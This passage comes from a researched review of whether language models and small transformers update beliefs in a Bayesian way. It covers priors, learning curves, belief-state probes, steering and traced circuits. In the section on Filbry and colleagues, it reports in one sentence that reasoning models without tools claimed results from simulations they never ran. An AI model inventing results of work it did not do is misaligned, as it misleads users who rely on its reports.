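They also compared the models with a rule that predicts the observed frequencies. For a variable with four possible values and only four examples, the order-averaged predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the frequency rule's by 0.76 bits. But the frequency rule is a weak alternative because it assigns zero probability to any value that has not yet appeared. Adding one to every count almost eliminated the difference, and the adjusted rule is itself Bayesian, with a uniform prior. The comparison therefore does not rule out any serious non-Bayesian alternative.

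The reply supports the claim that these models predict nearly as well as a Bayesian on simple data, but it requires dropping the claim that they update by Bayes' rule. A user also sees the answer for one order, not the average, and how much this worsens predictions varies a great deal. The difference was 0.002 nats per question for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 0.10 nats per token when the model had to answer questions from a set of retrieved passages.

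Averaging over orders does not obviously remove the drift either. Falck and colleagues reshuffled the observed data for every continuation, so their results already average over the order of the prompt, and the models still failed. But they did not reshuffle the generated samples, so a predictor that averaged over all orders at every step might do better.

Chlon and colleagues found that order-invariance and accuracy can conflict. They changed the position numbers that Qwen2.5-7B receives so that every example appeared to start at the same place. Variation between example orders fell by a factor of 21, but the loss rose by 0.020 nats. On a control task in which the first example mattered, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

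### Bad priors and bad updates

A poor prediction can come from a poor prior, which evidence should gradually correct. Suppose a predictor starts as if it had already seen seven heads and three tails, but the coin lands heads 20% of the time. After ten tosses with two heads, it gives heads a probability of 9/20, or 0.45. After 100 tosses with 20 heads, it gives 27/110, or about 0.25. An error in the update rule, by contrast, may not shrink as evidence accumulates.

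In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) used coin tosses to separate models' priors from their updates. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" from several open models with up to about eight billion parameters. Every model favoured heads before seeing any tosses. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing them actual tosses worked better. Three tosses improved the predictions considerably, although even 100 did not fully correct them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the deviation comes from bad priors and that the updates are broadly Bayesian.

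Their direct test of the updates is less convincing. They generated sequences of 100 tosses in which the bias changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through, and compared the models with a Bayesian predictor that gives less weight to older tosses. This predictor keeps weighted counts $\alpha$ of heads and $\beta$ of tails. At each toss it multiplies both by $\gamma$ and then adds one to the count for the new outcome. With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary Bayesian updating. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. Since the total weight settles at $1/(1-\gamma)$, these values correspond to a total weight of about eight tosses for the first model and two for the second.

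Gupta and colleagues describe this as local Bayesian updating with a slight discount, but a memory of two tosses is very short. Forgetting is also sensible when the bias really changes, so these sequences cannot show whether the models would forget too quickly with an ordinary coin. Moreover, once the total weight has settled, the forgetting predictor's probability of heads follows

$$p \leftarrow p + (1-\gamma)(z-p),$$

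where $z$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This is a gradient step of fixed size, and $\gamma = 0.75$ gives exactly the quarter-step learner that passed the martingale test. A good fit to the forgetting predictor therefore supports gradient descent as much as it supports Bayes' rule.

### Model size

One can avoid guessing a model's prior by measuring it. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took the prior, the likelihood and the posterior from the same model and checked whether they fit together. For two possibilities $c_1$ and $c_2$ and a piece of evidence $x$, Bayes' rule requires

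$$\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)} .$$

In one example, the possibilities are that a speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. Imran and colleagues compared the change the evidence actually makes to a model's probabilities with the change it should make under Bayes' rule. They calculated the correlation between the two over 6,460 cases.

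The correlation rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters. Across five model families, it correlated with the logarithm of the parameter count ($r = 0.906$). All the models had only been pretrained, and none had more than about 15 billion parameters.

A model's updates can correlate highly with those Bayes' rule requires and still be consistently too small. In the models for which Imran and colleagues list the slope, the actual change rose by only 0.30 to 0.48 for every unit it should have risen. At a slope of 0.4, evidence that favours one possibility by 4 to 1 would raise its probability from 50% to 64% instead of 80%. Noise in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slope, so it may explain some of this shortfall.

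The choice of measure probably explains why Gupta and colleagues found no clear benefit from model size. Both studies used the Pythia models, but Gupta and colleagues measured the distance from the correct probability, and the 12-billion-parameter model often did worse than smaller ones on that measure.

Word order complicates this test too. The author comes before the evidence in the text used to measure the likelihood, and after it in the text used to measure the posterior. Because these texts differ, even a perfect predictor of human writing might not give them matching probabilities.

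### What a learning curve can show

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, start from the curve that relates the number of examples to the probability of the next correct answer. Suppose that a model chooses between the right task, with prior $\rho^+$, and an alternative, with prior $\rho^-$, and that these give the correct answer probabilities of $P^+$ and $P^-$. If all $n$ examples are equally informative, Bayes' rule gives

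$$p(n) = \frac{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn+1} + \rho^-(P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn} + \rho^-(P^-)^{Kn}} .$$

With $K=1$, equal priors and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the formula is the two-coin predictor after a run of heads, and it gives 0.50, 0.68 and 0.76 for zero, one and two examples. Arora and colleagues add $K$ because an example can consist of several tokens and be more or less informative. $K$ also lets the formula fit a model that overweights or underweights evidence.

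They trained small transformers on GINC, the synthetic dataset of Xie and colleagues, and compared this formula with three others that have no Bayesian basis. The table gives the errors as fractions of the average probability:

| Formula | Fitted to the whole curve | Fitted to the first 5%, tested on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
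| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |

All four formulas fit the whole curve about equally well, so that fit is not evidence for Bayesian inference. The Bayesian formula had the smallest error in extrapolation, which is a better test. Its fitted priors were also roughly equal, matching the uniform mixture in the training data. For real models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant on datasets that included two multiple-choice reasoning benchmarks.

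A learning curve averages a model's performance over prompts of the same length, so it cannot show whether the model responds correctly to a particular misleading example. Arora and colleagues therefore say only that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation.

### Repeated answers to one question

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test, previously used with coins, to multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same question many times, keeping all the earlier answers in the prompt. Because there are only a few options, they could read the probability of every option at each step. In their main example, with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the prompt with a few answers drawn independently from the model reduced the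 drift, as did fine-tuning the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

The beliefs the model settled into were not necessarily good. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% after repeated answering. Five starting answers restored accuracy to 78% but worsened calibration, raising the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.13 to 0.20. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that coherence does not guarantee calibration.

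Levelling off is also easy to achieve without inference. A model that sampled its first answer from its initial probabilities and then repeated that answer forever would pass the martingale test exactly. The prompt contains no new evidence about the question, so this experiment tests whether the model's answers are consistent with each other and provides little evidence about how it learns from examples.

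### Beliefs that models state

A model's stated probabilities can differ widely from its token probabilities. A model might continue "the coin landed on" with "heads" 70% of the time and still answer "50%" when asked for the chance of heads. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the token probabilities of a model's answers explained only 4.9% of the variation in the confidence it stated. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports that the choice probabilities a model stated did not match its actual choices.

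Stated probabilities can still be informative. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief from many different responses and then tries to recover it from a single stated probability. The stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance for the best models but was a much poorer summary for weak ones. Researchers disagree about which kind of probability is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the measurement method can change which kind appears better, even when the model's responses stay the same.

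*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) first checked whether models' stated probabilities obey the basic rules of probability. A model breaks these rules if it gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, and betting on both at those odds guarantees a loss. When the researchers asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, the models usually broke such rules in more than half of the cases. Within a single conversation, Gemini-2.5-Pro broke them in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in one case out of 30. The models could apply the rules when their earlier answers were in view, but their answers in separate conversations did not reflect one consistent set of beliefs.

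The main test used invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the prior and all the probabilities needed to calculate the posterior. Without written reasoning, all five open models tested departed substantially from the correct posterior after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true class a probability over 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments did.

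With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact posterior, however many experiments they had seen. In a harder version of the task, where the posterior had no simple formula, reasoning models correctly proposed a simulation, but without tools they reported results from simulations they had not run. When Gemini-2.5-Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and its error fell almost to zero.

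This is the clearest case of language models following Bayes' rule, but Falck and colleagues tested a different process. The reasoning models here wrote out the formula and did the arithmetic over many forward passes. The prompt also supplied the likelihoods, so the models did not have to learn them from examples. We can therefore infer little from this result about whether a model carries out a Bayesian calculation within a single forward pass.

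Filbry and colleagues also had the models play Twenty Questions, and compared the models' beliefs about the hidden animal with those implied by their own judgements of each answer. Reasoning again made the two much more consistent, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In this game, however, the researchers measured beliefs by token probabilities for models without reasoning and by numbers the models stated for those with it, so the change in measurement may explain some of the improvement.

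## Whether posterior beliefs are stored and used inside the model

A network can match Bayesian predictions without storing a posterior, so testing its outputs cannot show whether it stores one. Researchers have therefore looked for posteriors in the activations, often in small networks trained on hidden Markov models. For a hidden Markov model, the forward algorithm described earlier gives the exact probability of each hidden state after every token, and this distribution is the belief state of an optimal observer.

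### The geometry of belief states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used processes that emit a token each time they move between hidden states. Their simplest example endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. The hidden state is the position in this cycle, and an observer who joins at an unknown point starts with a probability of 1/3 for each position:

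| Tokens seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every longer sequence leads to one of the last three beliefs. If each hidden state is drawn as a corner of a triangle, the seven beliefs are the centre, three points on the edges and the three corners. Shai and colleagues predicted that a linear map could recover the arrangement of beliefs for a process from the activations of a transformer trained on it.

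Three of these beliefs give the next token the same probabilities, but a good predictor still has to distinguish them because they lead to different predictions later. If the next token is a 0, the probability of another 0 after it is 1/3 for an observer who had seen nothing before, zero for one who had seen "1, 0", and one for one who had seen "0, 1".

The main experiment used Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. The beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear regression from the final residual stream to the exact beliefs. The regression reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression's predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

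A second process generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. Many of the 36 possible beliefs about this process give the same next-token prediction. No single layer contained the full arrangement of beliefs, but a regression on all the layers together recovered it. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched the true distances ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31). This comparison is a weaker test than it looks, because the regression was fitted to the beliefs and used several times as many activations as there were beliefs.

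Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs. Decoding also does not always show that training created the representations. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on four-state processes and could decode beliefs about as well from untrained networks as from trained ones. Decoding from the last four tokens alone worked at least as well. In Mess3, the regression error fell during training, so training contributed something there. But *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which reuses the trained Mess3 network for interventions, argues that probes without a penalty on large weights favour directions that fail intervention tests, and the original regression had no such penalty.

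### How attention approximates a recursive update

The exact update is recursive, since the belief after each token depends on the belief after the previous one. An attention layer processes all positions in parallel. In the first layer, each earlier position can supply information only about its own token and location, so a head can add up the tokens' separate contributions but cannot adjust one based on the others.

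Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a network might compute under this constraint. If $\pi$ is the belief before any tokens and $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$, their constrained belief is

$$c_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[P(S_d\mid z_s) - \pi\big].$$

The term in brackets is the change that token $z_s$ would justify if it were the only token seen. Old tokens matter less because the hidden state may have changed since. In Mess3 the state moves to each of the other two with probability $x$, which multiplies a token's contribution by $\zeta = 1-3x$ at every step. With $b(z)$ as the belief just after seeing only token $z$,

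$$c_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\zeta^{\,d-s}\,\big[b(z_s)-\pi\big].$$

This has the form of an attention output, which is a weighted sum of values. The theory therefore predicts that attention falls by the factor $\zeta$ with each step back, whatever the tokens are. It also predicts that each token's value vector points from the centre of the triangle towards the corner for the state that most often emits that token.

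Suppose that $x = 0.15$, so that $\zeta = 0.55$, and that each state emits its own token with probability 0.6. The first 0 raises the probability of its state from 0.333 to 0.6, a contribution of 0.267. After a second 0, the first one's contribution has shrunk to 0.147 and the second adds another 0.267:

| Tokens seen | Exact belief in the state that favours 0 | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
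| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0, 0 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
| A long run of 0s | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The constrained belief is too high because it treats each 0 as if the earlier 0s had not already made it likely. With more reliable tokens, the sum can exceed 1 and so is not a probability. For example, if each state emitted its own token with probability 0.85, two 0s in a row would give 1.13.

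Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3. For the settings in the example, the value vectors formed three clusters at the corners of a triangle, and attention fell at the predicted rate almost regardless of the tokens. The arrangement of activations after attention closely matched the constrained beliefs when the probability of a state's own token was between 0.2 and 0.6, and less closely outside that range. Piotrowski and colleagues cannot explain why the token embeddings at the first two positions pointed opposite to the predicted direction. They also have no formula for how the feedforward block then bends the arrangement of activations after attention into one close to the exact beliefs.

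The theory also predicts which networks will fail. If $x$ is above 1/3, $\zeta$ is negative, so a token's contribution should change sign with each step back. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head cannot produce this pattern. Two heads can, if their value vectors point in opposite directions and one covers even distances while the other covers odd ones. At $x = 0.5$, networks with one head produced the wrong geometry, and adding a second head corrected it. This is better evidence than a match between activations and theory, because networks without a supposedly necessary part failed as predicted. But Piotrowski and colleagues did not edit the intermediate beliefs to see whether the network's predictions changed accordingly.

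### Three values where the posterior has five

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, did make such an edit. Their training data consisted of groups of three symbols in random order. One symbol gave the value of a "parent" variable, plus or minus. The other two gave the values of its "children", each matching the parent with probability $p$. The data had three contexts, each with its own symbols and its own value of $p$ (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9).

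A network that has seen only children has to infer the parent. If $p = 0.8$, one plus child makes the odds of a plus parent 4 to 1, and two plus children raise them to 16 to 1. Two children that disagree leave the odds even. With $\lambda = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds can therefore take five values: $-2\lambda$, $-\lambda$, 0, $\lambda$ and $2\lambda$.

The researchers trained 45 networks with 4,051 parameters each. Only one attention layer in each network did anything useful, and it roughly averaged the tokens. The average of two plus children points as far towards "plus" as one plus child does, so after attention the direction that carries the belief has only three values: plus, minus and zero.

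The final layer normalisation supplies the missing factor of two. It divides the activations by their overall size, which also depends on which variables have already appeared. The vectors for the three variables sum to zero, so the average of any two is half as long as a typical single vector. The activations are therefore smaller after two children than after one, and dividing by this smaller size makes the belief component larger.

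A network that multiplies the average evidence by exactly the number of observations computes the exact posterior, because the result equals the sum of the evidence. Its steps still differ from repeated updating, and no single direction holds the posterior until the normalisation. This difference showed up in the network's errors in one context, where training never included predicting the parent after both children. There its log-odds were right after one child but fell short of $2\lambda$ after two that agreed, because the activations shrank only 67% as much as in the other contexts. The network is therefore only approximately Bayesian in that context, and the mechanism explains the direction of the error.

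The intervention added multiples of the belief direction after attention. This shifted the log-odds of the parent, by more after two children than after one, as the normalisation implies. The prediction for the unseen child also moved as Bayes' rule requires. For example, with $p = 0.8$, raising the probability of a plus parent from 0.8 to 0.94 should raise that of a plus child from 0.68 to 0.76. Changing one internal quantity changed both predictions in the right proportion, which is good evidence that the network uses it as a belief. Mohammadpour and Franke tested at most two equally reliable observations, so it is unclear whether normalisation could track the number of observations in a longer series.

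### Forcing a network to infer the task

Even if standard transformers predict well without isolating the hidden task, making them isolate it might help on unfamiliar inputs. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, tested this by compressing the examples into a short vector. A second network predicted the answer from only that vector and the query. The tasks included regression, classification, visual puzzles from intelligence tests and predicting the effects of switching off genes.

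The bottleneck gave no significant advantage, either on familiar inputs or on unfamiliar ones such as regression queries with three times the usual spread. In most tasks the vector already contained the true hidden variables, since a linear probe could recover them, and training the vector to contain them barely improved the predictions. Replacing the second network with the true prediction function, such as the product of the weights and the query in linear regression, greatly improved predictions on unfamiliar inputs in most tasks where the researchers knew the function. An exception was regression on the outputs of a small neural network, whose weights were too hard to infer from the examples. The networks were therefore better at inferring the task than at using the result to make predictions.

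The bottleneck did make the networks easier to control. Mittal and colleagues could edit the bottleneck vector and get predictions suited to a different task, but the same search for editable activations failed in a standard transformer. A standard transformer may have no single summary of the task, or the summary may be spread over more layers and positions than the search covered.

### A hidden variable planted in text

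Nobody knows the true hidden variables behind ordinary text, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, created text with a known one. As the language model Gemma-2-2B generated each token, he pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. He then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer from scratch on about 100 million tokens of this text. He computed the exact posterior using an optimal observer with access to Gemma and the rules of the ring.

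A linear probe recovered this posterior from the new network with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The probe's top prediction matched the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the optimal observer. A probe on a control network trained on text without the planted variable had a low $R^2$ but still identified the direction more often than chance. For a second control network, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven directions instead of a neighbour, the $R^2$ on the same test documents was 0.41. Most of what the probe found therefore did not depend on the network having learned the ring structure.

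The remaining difference does seem to come from the ring, since it disappeared in the part of each document before the first change of direction, where knowing the order of the ring does not help. Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each direction over these early tokens and looked for a plane in which the eight averages formed a circle. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true one fitted best in the main network but did not stand out in either control. However, Jerpelea did not intervene on the activations, so the results do not show that the network uses either the posterior or the ring.

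### Estimates and steering in language models

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the distribution. The model's activations traced a smooth curve as the true mean varied from 300 to 700, and another curve as the standard deviation varied.

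When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the predicted mean followed quickly. The predictions also became much more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

The curvature matters for interventions. Moving activations in a straight line from their average for a mean of 300 towards their average for a mean of 700 produced predictions centred on 500, but with far too large a spread. Moving them along the curve kept the spread close to the correct value of 100.

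Sarfati and colleagues describe these curves as representations of posteriors, but a model that stores only its best estimates of the mean and spread would produce nearly the same predictions. After 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of only about 10, which widens the optimal prediction by about half a per cent. The interventions changed last-layer activations, which the model converts directly into predictions, so they provide little evidence about how earlier layers use a belief.

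Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, relate examples to steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations during the forward pass. They treat examples as evidence and steering as a change of prior. Their main tests gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist. If $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ the strength of steering towards the persona, their formula for the log-odds of a fitting answer is

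$$\log\frac{P(\text{fits})}{P(\text{does not fit})} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ reflects the original prior, $a$ the effect of steering, and $\gamma$ the strength of the evidence. The exponent makes later examples count for less, as in Wurgaft and colleagues' account of training. A fitting answer becomes more likely than not when the sum rises above zero. If $\alpha$ were 0.5 and steering halved the sum's initial distance below zero, the model would need only a quarter as many examples.

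With four fitted numbers for each persona, the formula's predictions for held-out steering strengths had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. Half of the fitting answers were "yes" and half "no", so the vector was not simply favouring one word. But because the formula just adds the effects of steering and the evidence, it would also hold if steering changed a prior, acted like extra examples, or pushed the final answer after the model had weighed the evidence. The fit therefore supports a simple rule for combining the two effects, but only weakly supports the claim that steering acts on a stored prior.

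The formula describes average behaviour, not responses to individual prompts. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models it had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how the model carries out the update.

### A language model trained to imitate Bayesian choices

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test in a language model. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the user's preferences stay the same throughout. An ideal Bayesian assistant keeps a posterior over those preferences and recommends the flight with the highest expected value.

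They compared three versions of Gemma-2 9B. The first was the original model, the second had learned to copy the ideal assistant's recommendations, and the third had learned to predict the users' actual choices:

| Measure | Original | Trained on Bayesian recommendations | Trained on users' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ideal assistant | Near chance (0.33) | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Error of beliefs decoded after four rounds (KL divergence) | No clear signal | 0.25 | 0.40 |
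| Correct response to patched beliefs | Not listed | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement when an exact formula uses the decoded beliefs | Not listed | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The patching test averaged activations from examples where the ideal assistant was confident about one preference, such as a liking for low prices, and mixed this average into the activations of another conversation. The score gives equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not. The Bayesian-trained model scored well above chance, and a random vector of the same size had almost no effect. The model trained on users' choices stayed near chance, although beliefs could also be decoded from its activations.

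Patching worked best in layers 18 to 25. In the upper layers of the Bayesian-trained model, probes could still decode the beliefs, but patching them no longer steered the recommendation, perhaps because the model may already have used them. In the study of Qwen by Dai, Gao and colleagues, the layers where beliefs were decodable but interventions had no effect were the earliest ones.

Further tests separated the quality of the beliefs from how well each model used them. Patching beliefs from the Bayesian-trained model into the other fine-tuned model raised the latter's score from 0.52 to 0.61, still well below 0.77. Patching in the opposite direction lowered the Bayesian-trained model's score to 0.61. In the last row of the table, an exact formula applied to the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs did only slightly better than the model itself, so most of that model's remaining error lay in the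 beliefs. Applying the formula to the other model's beliefs raised the score by 0.09, so that model had failed to use some of what it had inferred, much like the bottleneck networks of Mittal and colleagues.

This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can produce beliefs that a language model uses, but weaker evidence that the model uses a whole posterior. The ideal recommendation depends only on the posterior mean of each preference, so a patch can correctly change the model's recommendation without conveying any uncertainty. The intervention was also coarse. It altered 33 tokens in each of eight layers, and editing one token in one layer had no effect. Because the original model performed near chance, the results do not show that ordinary pretraining produces such beliefs.

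Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the model updates round by round or gathers all the evidence at once, by blocking parts of its attention to allow only one of these at a time. Agreement with the ideal assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when the model could only update round by round, and to 0.68 when it could only gather the evidence at once. The 0.68 result fits the parallel computation that Piotrowski and colleagues found in small networks. But the model was not trained under either restriction, so some of the drop may be unrelated to how it updates.

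## Networks in which behaviour and circuit were tested together

Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded and changed the beliefs of a fine-tuned language model, but they did not work out the full circuit that computes them. Two 2026 studies of much smaller transformers, both from Gautam Reddy's group at Princeton, traced how the models made their predictions and compared those predictions with Bayesian ones. They are the closest tests so far of whether a Bayesian and a mechanistic account can both be true of the same network.

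### Four predictors for Markov chains

A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) drew $M$ chains with ten states each and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences of up to 256 states. Each layer had one attention head and one feedforward block. In the main experiments, $M$ ranged from 8 to 1,024.

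A network can memorize the chains and infer which one it is seeing, or it can estimate the transition probabilities from the prompt alone. Either way, it can use pairs of neighbouring states or only the frequencies of single states. In the formulas below, $a$ is the current state, $b$ is a possible next state and $C$ is the number of states. Of the $n$ states so far, $n_b$ are $b$, and of the $m_a$ moves from $a$, $m_{ab}$ led to $b$. Chain $k$ moves from $a$ to $b$ with probability $T^{(k)}_{ab}$ and spends a fraction $p_k(b)$ of its time in $b$.

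| Predictor | Probability of $b$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing, single states | $(n_b+1)/(n+C)$ | 0.43 |
| Generalizing, pairs | $(m_{ab}+1)/(m_a+C)$ | 0.75 |
| Memorizing, single states | Average of $T^{(k)}_{ab}$, weighted by $\prod_i p_k(s_i)$ | 0.50 |
| Memorizing, pairs | Average of $T^{(k)}_{ab}$, weighted by $p_k(s_1)\prod_i T^{(k)}_{s_{i-1}s_i}$ | 0.90 |

The example has two states, A and B, and two stored chains. The first chain switches state with probability 0.9 at each step, and the second with probability 0.1. The last column gives the probability that B follows the sequence A, B, A, B, A. Both chains spend half their time in each state, so single-state frequencies don't distinguish them, but the four switches in the sequence are 6,561 times as likely under the first chain.

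Only the pair-based predictors are Bayes-optimal, each for its own prior. The single-state predictors also come from Bayes' rule, but their likelihood wrongly treats successive states as independent.

Gibson and colleagues measured each network's distance from each predictor as the average KL divergence, giving equal weight to sequences from the training chains and from new ones. Early in training, nearly all networks were closest to the single-state generalizing predictor. Networks trained on few chains then moved to the single-state memorizing predictor and gradually to the pair-based one. With many chains, they jumped to the pair-based generalizing predictor. With an intermediate number of chains, they first generalized from pairs and later memorized.

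The attention patterns changed at the same points. While the predictions matched a single-state predictor, the first head spread its attention over the whole sequence. Once the predictions matched a pair-based predictor, the first head concentrated on the previous state. The second head then acted as an induction head in networks that generalized and attended to nearly everything in networks that memorized.

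### Two circuits

To trace the circuits, Gibson and colleagues divided the network into 23 connections between its parts. For each connection, they replaced the vector passing along it with its average over a batch of sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the important connections, disabled all the others at once, and then tried adding or removing single connections.

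The pair-based generalizing circuit is an induction circuit whose second head averages over all earlier matches, which gives the frequency of each next state. The first feedforward block re-encodes each pair of neighbouring states, a step that a textbook induction head does not need, and the second helps convert the frequencies into a prediction.

The pair-based memorizing circuit, which the researchers describe as an encoder, a pool and a decoder, starts in the same way but uses the pairs differently:

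1. The first head copies the previous state into each position.
2. The first feedforward block encodes each pair as a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$.
3. The second head averages these vectors over the sequence, giving $\varphi_n = \frac1n\sum_i \lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$.
4. The second feedforward block decodes $\varphi_n$ together with the current state into a prediction.

The average $\varphi_n$ is a function vector. Averaging suits Bayesian inference because the log-likelihood of a chain is a sum over pairs. In the two-state example, $\lambda$ could be a single number, $+\ln 9$ for a switch and $-\ln 9$ for a repeat. The encoding of a pair has to be nonlinear, because if it were a sum of one part for each state, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs.

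Both circuits take averages, but the Bayesian predictors also depend on the number of observations averaged. If A has always led to B, the pair-based generalizing predictor in the two-state example gives B a probability of 0.75 after two moves and 0.95 after 20, although the average is the same. Mohammadpour and Franke found that layer normalisation supplied the missing count in their networks. The circuits traced here do not show where the count comes from.

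To test the function vector, Gibson and colleagues copied the second head's output from one sequence (the donor) into a run on another (the recipient). The network then predicted as if it had inferred the chain from the donor but was still in the recipient's current state. This would be expected if the vector carried the posterior over chains. But a vector that carried only the pair frequencies could have the same effect if the last feedforward block computed the posterior from them.

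To test this, the researchers trained one set of artificial vectors to identify the chain and another to record pair frequencies, then compared how well linear decoders could recover each kind of information from these vectors and from the network's function vectors. When $M$ was small enough for the network's width, decoders identified the chain better from the function vectors than from the vectors trained on pair frequencies. They never recovered pair frequencies better from the function vectors than from the vectors trained to identify the chain. Comparing function vectors with vectors trained for the rival purpose is a more demanding test than comparing them with chance or an untrained network.

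The researchers traced the circuits in networks trained on 32 chains, which memorized, and 1,024 chains, which generalized. In those networks, the circuits kept much of their performance with every other connection disabled. Removing any connection made the predictions worse, and adding one helped little. But in networks that memorized 64 or 128 chains, the memorizing circuit performed poorly on its own and needed many more connections. Patching the function vector still worked there, so the vector's role is better established than the rest of the circuit.

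### What decides which circuit forms

A network trained near the lower threshold of about 94 chains can develop either circuit. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains from different random starting weights. Some formed an induction circuit early, while others did not form one within 50,000 steps. The training data and architecture therefore do not determine which predictor a network learns near this threshold, so a Bayesian theory based only on them cannot determine it either.

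The researchers explain the threshold as a race between memorization and the formation of the induction circuit. Memorization takes longer as the number of chains, $M$, increases, but the time needed to form the induction circuit hardly changes. The circuit that predicts better early on gets more weight in the output and therefore a larger share of later gradient updates, which slows the other circuit's development. As this explanation predicts, slowing the growth of attention to the previous state tenfold roughly doubled the threshold. Supplying the chain's identity to the second feedforward block, which speeds up memorization, raised the threshold about tenfold.

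A simplified model with eight main parameters explains why the induction circuit appears so suddenly. Small statistical regularities, including a slight tendency for sequences to return to the state before last, push both attention layers toward the circuit until the loss drops sharply. As the model predicted, when the researchers removed this tendency, attention to the previous state grew with the square of training time instead of linearly. The model also predicts how the delay before the drop depends on sequence length, but this failed with rotary position encoding, which the main networks used.

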